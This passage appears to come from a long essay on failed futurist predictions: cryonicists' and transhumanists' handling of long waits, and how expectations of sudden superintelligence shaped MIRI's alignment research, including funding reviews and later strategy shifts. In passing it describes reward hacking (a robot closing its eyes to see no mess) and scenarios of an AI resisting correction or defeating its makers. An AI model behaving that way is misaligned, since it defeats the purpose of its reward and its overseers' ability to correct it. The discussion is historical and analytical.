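Steady trends are also easier to predict than new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala argued in 2012 that people can estimate fairly well how long a known kind of work will take, but not when somebody will have an insight. Anyone who predicts that AI will arrive once computers are fast enough therefore has to show that no new insight is needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skipped that step. AI can now prove conjectures that had been open for decades, so whatever insights it needed did come, but that does not mean anyone could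 have predicted when.

A prediction can also come true without confirming the reasoning behind it. Kurzweil expected machines to match people once computers matched the brain, which he estimated at 20 million billion calculations a second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by 2019, but computers at that price were then about a thousand times too slow. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that he had overestimated progress in hardware and biology and done better on software. His prediction about AI still turned out roughly right, but through large data centres and training methods that he had not described in any detail. That success is therefore a poor reason to trust the same extrapolation when he applies it to ageing.

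## What transhumanists and cryonicists say about waiting

Interviews can show how people live with an expectation that stays unfulfilled for decades and how they explain the delay, while scored predictions show only how often the futurists were right. For *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation*, a doctoral dissertation at York University in Toronto, Jeffrey (2025) held 25 interviews over Zoom between the summers of 2021 and 2022, most of them longer than an hour. The dissertation's breakdown accounts for 23 of the interviewees: 14 transhumanists or close associates, and 9 scientists, technologists and philosophers from outside the movement. Jeffrey asked open questions about their careers, religion, superintelligence and the future, then went through the transcripts three times, first to record themes, then to compare them with the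 research questions, and finally to interpret them. Jeffrey had expected AI to dominate the conversations, but the transhumanists also wanted to talk about many other things.

Jeffrey wrote to 26 transhumanists to get those 14 interviews, and found many of them by asking each interviewee to suggest others. This works well in a small community whose members know one another, but it mostly reaches people who are still in touch. Someone who expected uploading by 2020 but lost interest in 2010 was probably never suggested. We can therefore learn from the interviews why people say they stayed, but very little about why others left. The interviews also depend on memory, and a person describing in 2021 what they believed in 1995 knows how things turned out. Jeffrey acknowledges a related problem, that people are unlikely to be very critical of their own worldview.

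### A movement as old as fire

Several interviewees described transhumanism as very old. An engineer told Jeffrey that "we've been transhumanists since we invented fire", and transhumanist writers have claimed the Epic of Gilgamesh and the alchemists' search for an elixir of life as forerunners. Jeffrey considers this an anachronism. People have always wanted to escape death, but the movement took its modern form only around 1990, and the people who first controlled fire were not trying to become posthuman. Jeffrey thinks this selective history makes a recent and contested set of goals look like a permanent part of human nature.

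It also changes how long the wait seems. Someone who dates the movement from the first issue of *Extropy* in 1988 has seen more than thirty years pass without uploading or assemblers. For someone who dates it from the first campfire, thirty years is a short time, and every invention since then counts as a success. The engineer pointed out that heart transplants and in vitro fertilisation had also met with moral and religious objections before people accepted them. Those precedents show that public opinion can change, but they are poor evidence that uploading is feasible, because nobody has uploaded a person, whereas surgeons were already transplanting hearts while the public argued about it.

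A representative of the US Transhumanist Party argued similarly that "all technologies were speculative until they were developed". That is true, but technologies that nobody managed to develop were speculative too.

Not all the interviewees thought this way. One criticised the "inevitable-ist" transhumanists and compared them to Marxists who had been sure the revolution was coming. The leader of a religious transhumanist group said that many transhumanists were really bad at history, perhaps because they preferred to think about the future.

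### A hundred-year window

People often ask one of Jeffrey's interviewees, a prominent advocate of cryonics, when doctors will revive the first patient. The advocate admits not knowing, says a 100-year window is perhaps possible with reasonable confidence, and won't narrow it much further "because I'll be wrong". The advocate also joked that cryonics would attract far more members if its promoters lied and guaranteed revival on 7 July 2084.

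A 100-year window is a real prediction, though a weak one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that revival is feasible and, if it is, that it is equally likely to come in any of the next 100 years. After 30 years without a revival, their confidence that it is feasible should fall to about 41%. If the window only opens in 50 years, the same 30 years should not change their confidence. The prediction fails if the window closes with nobody revived, but hardly anyone who makes it today would be alive to see that.

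The joke about 2084 bears on why the cryonicists' expectation has no date. Vagueness is a poor way to recruit people, because customers want a date, and few have signed up in over fifty years. The advocate called cryonics the worst possible way to get rich quick. An advocate has reasons to appear honest, but the small membership supports the claim. Vagueness probably does more to keep existing members than to attract new ones, because no predicted year can pass and disappoint them.

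The Extropians had a similar attitude. In an interview for Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist*, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *That was then, this is now, Robin Hanson edition*, Robin Hanson recalled their parties in big houses in Palo Alto. He said members thought of themselves as people who could see where the future was going when others could not: "Eventually — eventually — we'd be right, but who knows exactly when." The ideas at the parties energised Hanson, but his wife was put off and thought the people a little weird.

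Parties like these offered friendship as well as an expectation, and the friendship did not depend on anything being invented. Several of Jeffrey's interviewees described the same attraction. One recalled that readers of *Extropy* suddenly discovered that other people thought as they did. Another, who found the mailing lists as an undergraduate, was delighted to see posts from people they had been reading about. Friendship explains why people kept turning up better than it explains why they kept believing. Even so, the former undergraduate said that members tended to leave the lists when they had a doctorate to finish or a company to start, and that going back was now sad.

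### Something to do in the meantime

Cryonics members have practical tasks they can make progress on before they die, whether or not anyone is getting closer to reviving a patient. One is arranging payment. According to the prices Jeffrey cites, preserving a whole body in the United States costs $200,000, and preserving only the head costs $80,000. Members commonly cover this with a life-insurance policy and also pay regular dues. They also have to make sure that someone will act quickly when they die. One interviewee wore a medallion identifying the wearer as a cryonics member, but admitted that it would probably be useless in a sudden collapse because nobody nearby would know what to do. This member wanted a "cryo buddy" to speak up in an emergency, and needed to tell relatives about the contract without seeming weird.

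Enthusiasm for cryonics did not always lead people to sign a contract. The leader of a transhumanist group with more than a thousand members said at least a few of them had signed up. The leader had not, and was waiting for a better procedure that some start-ups were developing. That is a reasonable choice for a healthy person in their forties, though a better procedure may always be on the way. A science writer had decided against cryonics because it would mean giving up control over who revived them and into what kind of world. Neither the leader nor the writer had made the kind of commitment Festinger's theory requires, which involves sacrifice and is hard to undo, so dissonance over a cryonics contract cannot be what kept them interested.

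More of the interviewees had daily health routines. Two of them took supplements and practised intermittent fasting. One also went to the gym about four times a week, tried to sleep seven and a half hours a night, and prayed and meditated. They hoped to live long enough to benefit from later technology, but exercise and sleep are good for people even if no rejuvenation treatment ever arrives. The case for supplements is weaker, since many have little evidence behind them.

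A science communicator who writes about ageing explained the reasoning behind these routines. A first treatment might add a few months or years to a person's life, and during that time researchers might develop a second treatment that adds more. Jeffrey counted this person among the non-transhumanists, although Kurzweil's forecasts about life extension rest on much the same idea. The communicator predicted drugs that slow or partly reverse some aspects of ageing within five to ten years, and some kind of gene therapy for longevity within about twenty. Counting from the interview, the ten years for the drugs end by 2032.

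The communicator blamed much of the delay on money. Metformin, a cheap diabetes drug with a long safety record, had shown some promise against ageing, but researchers had spent about five years looking for the last tens of millions of dollars for a trial. Regulators normally approve drugs for particular diseases, and ageing does not count as one. The US government's main research programme on the biology of ageing spent about $350 million a year, or roughly a dollar per American. Lack of funding is a convenient excuse for any technology that has not arrived, but in this case the explanation could be tested. A trial of three to five years would show whether metformin slows ageing, whereas nobody can describe a comparable trial for reviving a cryonics patient.

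### What people who work in biostasis expect

Biostasis is the broader name for preserving bodies or brains in the hope of reviving them later. In 2025, 22 people who work in the field, including some with expertise in neuroscience, cryobiology and clinical care, took part in a group forecasting exercise. Most thought scientists were probably decades away from preserving a whole mammal at low temperature and proving they could reverse it. They expected the same result in a human to come later still, if ever.

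The forecast is cautious for a group with strong reasons to be hopeful. Several of the researchers who ran the exercise work in biostasis, and anyone who decides that revival is hopeless is unlikely to stay in the field. The participants were probably more optimistic than most cryobiologists, so their doubts about an early date are stronger evidence than their belief that revival is possible. Their answers also differ greatly from Drexler's 1995 forecast that cryonics patients would have been revived by now.

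They largely agreed that the way to judge a preserved brain in the meantime is to check whether the connections between its cells have survived, since nobody can revive a patient to see whether the method worked. They assume these connections hold a person's memories and personality, so a brain with its connections intact still contains the information a future doctor would need. This gives practitioners something to measure and improve now, but they could get steadily better scores for decades without learning whether anyone can be brought back.

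They also thought present-day biostasis was most likely to fail for practical reasons. Preservation might not be good enough even under ideal conditions, patients might die too far from a team that could help, or the team might carry out the procedure badly. Engineers and medical staff can work on all of these problems without knowing how revival would work.

The participants thought whole brain emulation, or uploading, was the method most likely to be first to revive people preserved with today's techniques. They considered molecular nanotechnology, the route Drexler proposed in 1985, nearly as likely to be technically feasible. But they disagreed about whether an emulation would be the original person or only a copy, so even if engineers produced one, cryonicists might still argue about whether the first revival had happened.

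### Many goals, some of them met

Transhumanists can count even more things as success. Jeffrey's interviewees gave similar definitions of transhumanism, such as using technology to overcome the basic limits of the human condition, but disagreed about what followed from it. Some summed up its aims as superintelligence, "super longevity" and "super happiness". The cryonics advocate did not think eliminating suffering was a core aim. Another interviewee said transhumanism has no theory of value of its own, so people can combine it with almost any religion or political outlook. Three interviewees said transhumanism had helped them through a crisis of faith, while others were firmly against religion.

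Jeffrey argues that this flexibility first attracted people and then divided them. Most members agreed that technology would change things quickly and that individuals should have the right to use it. They disagreed about safety regulation, public health insurance and what to do if only the rich could afford enhancement. According to one interviewee, Russia had transhumanist factions for Putin, against Putin and against government altogether, and the two Italian organisations each considered the other fascist. The groups competed for the same donors, and Jeffrey concludes that their divisions slowed the movement.

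The same divisions may have made waiting easier, although Jeffrey does not make this argument. Someone who lost hope in assemblers could take up longevity or AI without leaving their friends, and a bad forecast by one faction did not have to embarrass another. With several goals, at least one was also likely to advance. AI has advanced a great deal since the interviews, so a person who hoped for superintelligence, long life and happiness now has progress to point to. That progress is little evidence that doctors will be able to stop ageing, except to the extent that AI speeds up medical research.

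Many interviewees thought transhumanism had already partly succeeded, and mentioned smartphones, gene editing with CRISPR, and television dramas about uploading. One called it a tragedy that the movement had "succeeded so well at becoming part of the Zeitgeist" that there was little point in calling oneself a transhumanist any more. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, told Gizmodo in 2022 that we live "in a partially transhuman world", and gave a similar list that included wearable devices, virtual reality and RNA vaccines.

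Some of this is fair, since transhumanists were discussing gene therapy and wearable computers when few other people were. But the items that arrived were mostly the modest ones. A smartphone is not an obvious step towards indefinite life, and a drama about uploading shows only that the idea is familiar. Sandberg was more critical of the movement than his list suggests. He said that "nothing gets older faster than future visions", and gave as an example the 1990s expectation that life extension was imminent.

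An organisation can also succeed by its own standards even if none of the technology arrives. When the Extropy Institute closed in 2006, it announced that its mission was "essentially completed". Jeffrey reports that its goals had been to develop a philosophy, encourage debate about improving the human condition, and build a culture of activists who would take these ideas to the public. The board thought the institute had met these goals through its journal, conferences, email lists and public appearances. By that standard the board was probably right, since the institute had not promised to make anyone immortal.

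### Dropping the name

Many organisations that grew out of the movement have stopped using its vocabulary. The World Transhumanist Association became Humanity+ in 2008. The Singularity Institute sold its name, its web address and the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, before becoming MIRI. One interviewee told Jeffrey that "the successful organizations don't use the term" transhumanism. Friends of the writer David Wood urged him to keep the word off the cover of a book he was writing about the subject because they thought it was toxic.

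Interviewees said groups changed their names because the word "transhumanism" put people off, because academics distrust anything ending in "-ism", and because nobody wanted to be associated with Jeffrey Epstein, who had funded transhumanist causes. Humanity+ also wanted to look less marginal and to distance itself from eugenics. None of these reasons involves a failed prediction. The interviewees would know their own reasons better than an outsider, but they might also prefer not to mention an embarrassing one. Whatever the motive, a new name makes an old record harder to find. Someone who discovers MIRI today may not learn that it predicted superhuman AI for 2008 or 2010 under another name.

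The meaning of a name can also change. Abou Farman attended an earlier Singularity Summit for his anthropological fieldwork, and his account made it sound casual and almost underground. After reading it, Jeffrey went to Singularity University's 2017 summit in San Francisco and found a technology conference where start-ups were looking for investors. The two events drew rather different crowds, so attendance at both would not be a consistent measure of interest in the singularity.

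The interviewees who said that transhumanism faded because it succeeded may be right, but the label would also have faded if people had lost hope and left. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to ask former members why they left. The writer George Dvorsky comes close to being one. He co-founded the Toronto Transhumanist Association, organised a conference in 2004 and thought of little besides transhumanism for years. By 2022, when he wrote about the movement for Gizmodo, he was hardly involved. He did not describe a crisis of belief or disappointment over a particular prediction. His interests had moved to spaceflight, and transhumanism had become background noise to him.

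This gradual drift is unlike what happens after a failed prophecy. It is also easy to miss, because Dvorsky still chaired the board of an institute he had helped found, and a membership list would have shown him as active. The people he quotes mostly agree with Jeffrey's interviewees about why the label faded, but the community is so small that the two sets of interviews may include some of the same people, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Dvorsky's account also only partly makes up for the missing accounts of people who left early and never wrote about it.

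### Extropians who checked

The archive of the Extropians' mailing list has an advantage over interviews because it preserves what members wrote at the time. Some members openly looked for mistakes. When Randy Smith called for the list's failed predictions, Greg Burch, a vice president of the Extropy Institute, checked his own in *Volunteers search extropian archives for bad predictions?* (Burch, 2001). His predictions covered the years 2000 to 2015, and he had published them with comments from the list. He thought he had been too optimistic about space technology, which he called characteristic of him, and slightly too cautious about computers.

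In March 2001 he also judged that his medical and biotechnology predictions had been "spot-on". That was much too early to say, little more than a year into a period that ran to 2015. His praise is also less convincing because he was assessing his own predictions. Still, he had written them down where others could criticise them, and he named a field in which he had been wrong.

Five years earlier, another member had warned the list about extending trends too far. Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, recommended a 1961 article by the writer G. Harry Stine as a lesson for anyone who liked making predictions. Stine had graphed various quantities over time, seen the curves bend steeply upward, and extended them. The extended curves implied that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces, that by 1982 crewed vehicles would reach almost infinite speed, and that anyone born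 after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. Stine also thought engineers might build a computer with as many circuits as the human brain by 1970, and wondered whether such machines would think.

Gregory Sullivan noticed that many of the ideas behind the singularity were already in this article. He also pointed out that Moore's law, the Extropians' favourite trend, had changed since Moore first stated it. The original version had the number of components on a chip doubling every 12 months, while people in 1996 usually said 18. Over nine years, doubling every 12 months multiplies the number by 512, while doubling every 18 months multiplies it by 64.

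But he was less critical of Stine's prediction about immortality, writing that it might turn out to be largely accurate if nanotechnology succeeded quickly. He was thus using one unconfirmed expectation to defend another, as in Drexler's forecasts.

Sullivan also commented on a drawing of a Moon colony with a swimming pool, a zoo and a golf area, for which Stine's article gave no year. "Good move," he wrote. He was joking, but a forecaster who wanted to avoid appearing in the next such message could take it as practical advice. Members could learn from a failed prediction either to study the trend more carefully or to leave out the date.

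## How expectations of superintelligence shaped alignment research

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who posted to the same mailing list, originally wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. In the early 2000s he came to believe that it would be a catastrophe unless its designers first solved what is now called the alignment problem, which almost nobody was studying. But his expectations about how superintelligence would arrive hardly changed, and they determined much of what the first alignment researchers worked on.

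### From promise to warning

In *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996), then 17, wrote to a technologist who had praised nanotechnology in Fortune magazine that something far more powerful was coming. He argued that computers double in speed every 18 months, and that once computers do the research, each doubling also doubles the speed of the researchers. The next 18 months' worth of work would then take 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and so on. The sum 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … is 36 months, after which computing power would be infinite. He admitted that the argument was "actually totally implausible" as it stood. He meant the prediction as good news, because people would be able to redesign their own minds, think millions of times faster and stop feeling pain.

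The sum works only if every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each one takes twice as much as the last, the researchers' added speed only offsets the added work, and computers keep doubling every 18 months. Much of the later argument about how suddenly AI would improve concerns this assumption.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which Yudkowsky announced to the Extropians on the first day of the year, set out a programme for bringing about the Singularity. He wanted to write a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gains each time to make further improvements. He was in a hurry because he feared a nanotechnology disaster, which he thought a superintelligence could prevent. In a message from this period, reprinted in *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*,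 he gave this as his reason for not "being picky about what kind of Singularity I'll accept". He expected governments to obstruct the work. He argued that supporters should resist attempts to regulate AI and evade any that succeeded, and that the programmers might have to move to Australia or China.

Eliezer Yudkowsky at first expected volunteers and a new software industry to do most of the work, because a mind was too complex for any one project. The institute he wanted to found would mainly take the last step. *The next 100 months*, a scenario from 1999, has the institute do this with spare computing time lent by people around the world. After he and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he added a note to the plan that reduced the timetable to three stages of a seed AI "designed by a private research team". He explained that he now understood seed AI better, and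 cited a new version of his own design document, not an experiment. The idea that a small team could build superintelligence by itself influenced alignment research for the next fifteen years, even though it rested on so little evidence.

In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), Malo Bourgon, chief executive of MIRI (the institute's current name), gives a different reason for the early haste, which is that the founders assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality, so a superintelligence would be good without special effort. MIRI's website also gives speeding up AI as the founding aim. That assumption and the race against nanotechnology were probably both real reasons, though the later accounts leave out the race. By June 2001 the assumption about morality was already weakening. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated benevolence as something designers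 would have to build in, because an AI's psychology would differ from a human's.

Yudkowsky fully reversed his position in late 2002, when he looked back at an AI he had proposed in 1997 and worked out what it would have done. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls concluding that it would have killed everyone. He says he had failed to revise his beliefs for six years. One reason was status. People trying to build general AI admired those who were ready to write code, and he could not bring himself to say he wasn't. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) describes his younger self "finding new justifications for just the same plan".

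Yudkowsky's account is a candid description of someone defending a belief. It resembles what dissonance theory describes, except that no prediction had failed. He wrote it from memory about six years after the events and says in it that memory fades, but dated records fit it fairly well. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reports that the institute launched a programming language for its future AI in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003.

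Yudkowsky still expected a small team to build a seed AI whose intelligence would rise suddenly. In April 2003 he was still looking for "extremely bright programmers", and hoped to attract them with a book about rationality, which probably became the essays on LessWrong. His institute's tax forms show that it moved away from the plan to build the machine only gradually. Until 2006 its stated purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". From 2013 it was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence had a good effect, and to build one only "as necessary".

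A promise with a target date had become a conditional warning, which is much harder to refute. The best explanation for the change is the one Yudkowsky gives, that he noticed a flaw in his reasoning. He does not seem to have been escaping a failed prediction, because none of his dates had yet passed. Money is also an unlikely motive, since Peter Thiel began funding the institute only about three years later. Yudkowsky found the flaw late, and he corrected his conclusion without re-examining most of the premises.

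### From the picture to the mathematics

Yudkowsky and his colleagues studied the questions that anyone would want answered beforehand if they believed a small team was about to switch on a program that could rewrite itself and would pursue a goal the team had explicitly specified. The program might soon become too powerful for anyone to correct, so the team would get only one attempt.

One question was what goal a superintelligent AI should have. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the AI should do roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. This avoids writing today's moral opinions into a machine that nobody can later change, but programmers still have to define "would want" precisely enough for a computer.

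Another question was whether the program's goal would survive its changes to itself. A cautious program might accept only changes it can prove safe. But by a theorem of mathematical logic, a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. The program therefore cannot fully verify the reasoning of even an exact copy of itself, let alone an improved version. Researchers call this the problem of reflection, and they looked for weaker kinds of trust that would be enough.

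The program also has to predict what a new piece of code will do without running all of it. Researchers therefore studied logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. Someone who has not calculated a distant digit of pi might reasonably put the chance that it is a 7 at one in ten. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because the definition of pi determines the digit, so the probability that it is a 7 must be either 0 or 1.

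Alignment researchers took up decision theory because an AI might deal with copies of itself, or with others who can predict what it will do. The standard theories disagree about how to choose in such cases. A program that starts with a faulty decision rule may replace it with one that its designers cannot easily foresee.

MIRI decided in 2013 to concentrate on mathematics, and in 2014 it brought these problems together in a technical agenda, calling the work agent foundations. The belief that people would get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence explains why the work was so theoretical, since they could not use trial and error if they would not survive a failure.

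In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky gave three reasons for assuming that AI would make a sudden jump in intelligence. It was the cautious assumption, it discouraged people from building AI without understanding it, and he thought large jumps were likely. Only the third is a reason to believe that a jump will happen, while the others are reasons to prepare for one. An organisation with a handful of researchers could not prepare for both a jump and slow progress.

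Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question at length in late 2008. Hanson expected improvements to come from many contributors across the economy, not from one project that pulled far ahead. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky suggested a way to make the dispute testable. Each side should draw a curve of how much extra intelligence a given amount of thought produces, then state which curves the history of evolution, computer chips and chess programs had already ruled out. The 36-month sum follows from one such curve. The proposal was good because it asked believers as well as sceptics to say what evidence would count against them.

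Expectations may not be the only reason MIRI worked on mathematics, which also suited the people it recruited and the money it had. Many of them came through LessWrong, where participants discussed probability and decision theory, and the institute began holding workshops on logic in November 2012. Its budget was still only about $2 million a year in 2016, and mathematics costs much less than training large neural networks.

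A comparison of research fields suggests that expectations also mattered. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) traces the histories of three groups that study the risks of AI. AI safety researchers feared extinction, and worked on forecasting and on giving AI the right values. Researchers who feared discrimination worked on mathematical definitions of fairness. Those who feared accidents with robots and vehicles tried to guarantee that a machine would stay within safe limits. In each field, the problems researchers chose matched the danger they expected. But the robotics researchers were also trained in control engineering, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of fear from the effect of training.

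### Researchers who expected ordinary machine learning

Paul Christiano, a researcher trained in mathematics, had collaborated with MIRI and shared its worry about powerful AI. But he thought such AI might well come from gradual improvements in machine learning, in which programs adjust themselves to fit examples or earn rewards. If so, researchers could look for early versions of the danger in existing systems, try a remedy, and try again when it failed.

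*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, sets out a research programme using the example of an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot doesn't need to be superintelligent to go wrong. It might knock over a vase because its reward depends only on clearing up dirt, or shut its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no mess. Researchers call the second fault reward hacking, which means that a system gets a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

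Christiano and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in 2017. In their method, a person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. A second program learns to predict these choices, and the robot is then trained to move in ways the program predicts the person would prefer. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make, without anyone having to define a backflip. Companies later used the same idea to make chatbots helpful.

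Christiano had much the same fear as MIRI's researchers, knew enough mathematics to do their kind of work, and had done some of it. He differed from them mainly in how he expected AI to arrive. This is fairly strong evidence that expectations shaped the research agendas, though it comes from only one person.

In May 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda, about making machine learning systems safe. A researcher commenting on *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* (2016) called the scenario behind it "relatively pessimistic". In that scenario, there might not be much time, and AI might be built with methods no better understood than the deep learning of the day, which uses neural networks with many layers. MIRI treated this scenario, which is close to what happened, as a misfortune, while Christiano treated it as a plausible way for AI to develop.

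### A funder examines the work

Cryonics never had a funder who could demand results, and MIRI largely lacked one for its first fifteen years. Several of MIRI's larger donors first heard of it through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. In 2016 Open Philanthropy closely reviewed MIRI's research before deciding on a grant.

MIRI submitted five recent results, four on logical uncertainty and one on reflection. At the funder's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, because the funder wanted to know what additional researchers would achieve. Four technical advisers, Christiano, Amodei, Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, divided up the four written papers, with two advisers reading each paper. The funder also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, one of its programme officers, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda would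 make AI safer.

Reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though they praised one paper about reflection. The funder compared the total output with what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

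MIRI had predicted that, without much longer discussions, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. They were unimpressed. If MIRI was right about why, their reaction is very little evidence about the quality of the research. But in that case MIRI could not count its correct prediction as evidence in its favour either, and nobody had a better test.

A better objection to the review is that all four advisers had also co-written *Concrete Problems*, so they were judging a rival to their own approach. But the most sympathetic of them, Christiano, had thought about the subject longest, and the funder called its view of the agenda's relevance tentative.

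Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date and said it would help to double the research team again. The funder's reasons for the grant had little to do with MIRI's papers. MIRI had described the problem of giving AI the right values in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was interested. The funder also thought that MIRI might bring more researchers into a neglected field, and that the reviewers might be wrong. However, it thought MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem.

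Open Philanthropy warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research. It renewed the grant the next year, for $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the renewal largely to one very positive review, by an outstanding machine-learning researcher, of MIRI's method for handling logical uncertainty. On balance, the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. In February 2019 it added $2,652,500 over two years.

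Support rose from $500,000 a year to well over $1 million a year, although most of the advice was still not favourable. Funding an unusual approach with a small chance of being right can be reasonable if the problem might decide humanity's future and few people are working on it. The size of the grants is therefore no evidence that the mathematics was working. The promise had become a requirement, as van Lente would predict, but one strong review was almost enough to meet it.

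Funding does not explain MIRI's choice of research well. Its largest institutional donor doubted the mathematics and thought work closer to machine learning might turn out better. If MIRI had chosen its research to attract funding, it would have moved towards deep learning. It began doing more engineering in 2017, but moved away from deep learning.

### Changing course

In the new programme, MIRI tried to find entirely different foundations for AI that would be transparent from the start and would not depend on gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments used to train neural networks. MIRI kept most of the results secret, so outsiders could not judge them. In December 2019 it still reported "steady progress".

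A year later, MIRI gave up on the project. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main work. He could not say whether the execution was poor, the subject too hard, or the theory flawed. The project did not fail for lack of money. MIRI spent about $7.4 million that year, had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy alone, and did not hold a formal fundraiser.

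Expectations about when general AI would arrive best explain the decision to stop. Soares wrote that the field was working under a deadline, and that the work stopped partly because progress was too slow given how soon he thought general AI might arrive. For someone who expected it in 2080, the same progress might have justified another ten years' work. Skills became a factor afterwards, when some staff left because the institute was moving away from the work that suited them.

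This was a public admission of failure by people who had spent several years on the project, but they remained "quite pessimistic" about most other proposals and doubted that their next work would resemble what was popular elsewhere. Their pessimism was defensible, since the failure of one approach does not show that another will succeed. But if AI was going to come from deep learning, the failure to find an alternative made methods designed for deep learning more important, even if those methods were poor.

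In 2023 MIRI changed course again, putting policy and public communication ahead of research. It would try to persuade governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon explained the change in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and they had been surprised by how sensibly the public and politicians responded to warnings of extinction after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

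MIRI's attitude to governments changed greatly between 2000 and 2024. In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted to evade regulation. Some years later MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, argued that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce because AI would bring such large benefits and competitive advantages, and gave this as a reason to build a friendly AI. By 2024 it was working for such a treaty, though it still considered success very unlikely.

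This time MIRI chose work that its staff were less skilled at. One member added a dissent to the announcement, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength and that it should keep putting substantial effort into it. There is also no sign that the institute was desperate for money. At the end of that year, MIRI (2024) reported just over two years of reserves, more than it had usually had when it held fundraisers. Changed expectations are again the best explanation, and the new information came from outside the institute.

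According to the 2024 update, Soares and Yudkowsky think people are not yet intelligent enough to attempt alignment. They would prefer to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by uploading minds, and leave the problem to the smarter people who result. Yudkowsky had also promoted faster minds in 1996, but as one of the rewards of the singularity rather than as protection against it. A commenter on the announcement objected that uploading seems to be many decades away and dangerous AI only a few years.

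### The old picture beside present systems

How does the picture from the early 2000s compare with the AI that companies have built?

| Expected | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A small project builds it | A few large companies lead, and spend billions of dollars |
| It improves itself suddenly | Models improved step by step over several years; AI now does a growing share of AI research |
| It pursues an explicit goal | Developers shape behaviour through training on text, tasks and feedback, and nobody writes the goal as a formula |
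| There is only one attempt | Developers have corrected many models after mistakes; nobody knows whether this will work on a system able to resist |

The prediction that a small project would build superintelligence was wrong. So was the expectation that AI would have an explicit goal, at least for existing systems. The 2016 advisers' doubts about agent foundations have held up so far, since companies make their models safer mainly with methods that grew out of machine learning and owe very little to the mathematics of reflection.

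A sudden rise in intelligence could still happen. AI has improved greatly without one, which counts against the early form of the argument, in which a program starts out less intelligent than a person and quickly surpasses everyone. But that argument was always about what happens when AI does the research, which it has begun to do only recently. If AI soon improves much faster, Yudkowsky will have been right that AI would speed up its own improvement, but wrong about how capable it would be when this began. MIRI can also still claim that people get only one attempt at alignment, if it applies the claim only to the first system powerful enough to defeat its makers. That version is easier to defend, but evidence from weaker systems can't count against it.

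### Does it count that AI understands us?

The sharpest argument about the old claims concerns human values. In Yudkowsky's parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a person wants a machine to get their mother out of a burning building. They wish for her to be far from the building's centre, which the machine could achieve by blowing her out of the building. The wish omits her life, her health and a great deal else that the person cares about.

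In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model (a system trained to predict text). When people asked it for help, it usually did what they meant. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that MIRI's leaders should therefore think alignment somewhat easier than they had said. The argument depends on separating three things. An AI might understand human values, meaning it could predict what people would approve of. People might have a specification of those values that they can consult to find out how good an outcome is. And an AI might care about the values, so that it acts on them.

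Barnett agreed that MIRI had never doubted that a superintelligence would understand us, and that it had always said making one care about what we want would be hard. But he pointed out that MIRI's writers had also said it would be hard to specify what we want. Soares wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk he illustrated the danger with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because its instructions leave out most of what Mickey cares about. Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to providing a specification about as good as an ordinary person's judgment, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and get a sensible answer.

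Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the difficulty was in shaping its goals. Barnett answered that he had said the same thing, and that Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim Barnett had not made. Another reply in MIRI's defence compared consulting GPT-4 to phoning a stranger and asking what is good. The argument was that the call would also provide a human-level judgment of values, but nobody thinks it would solve alignment.

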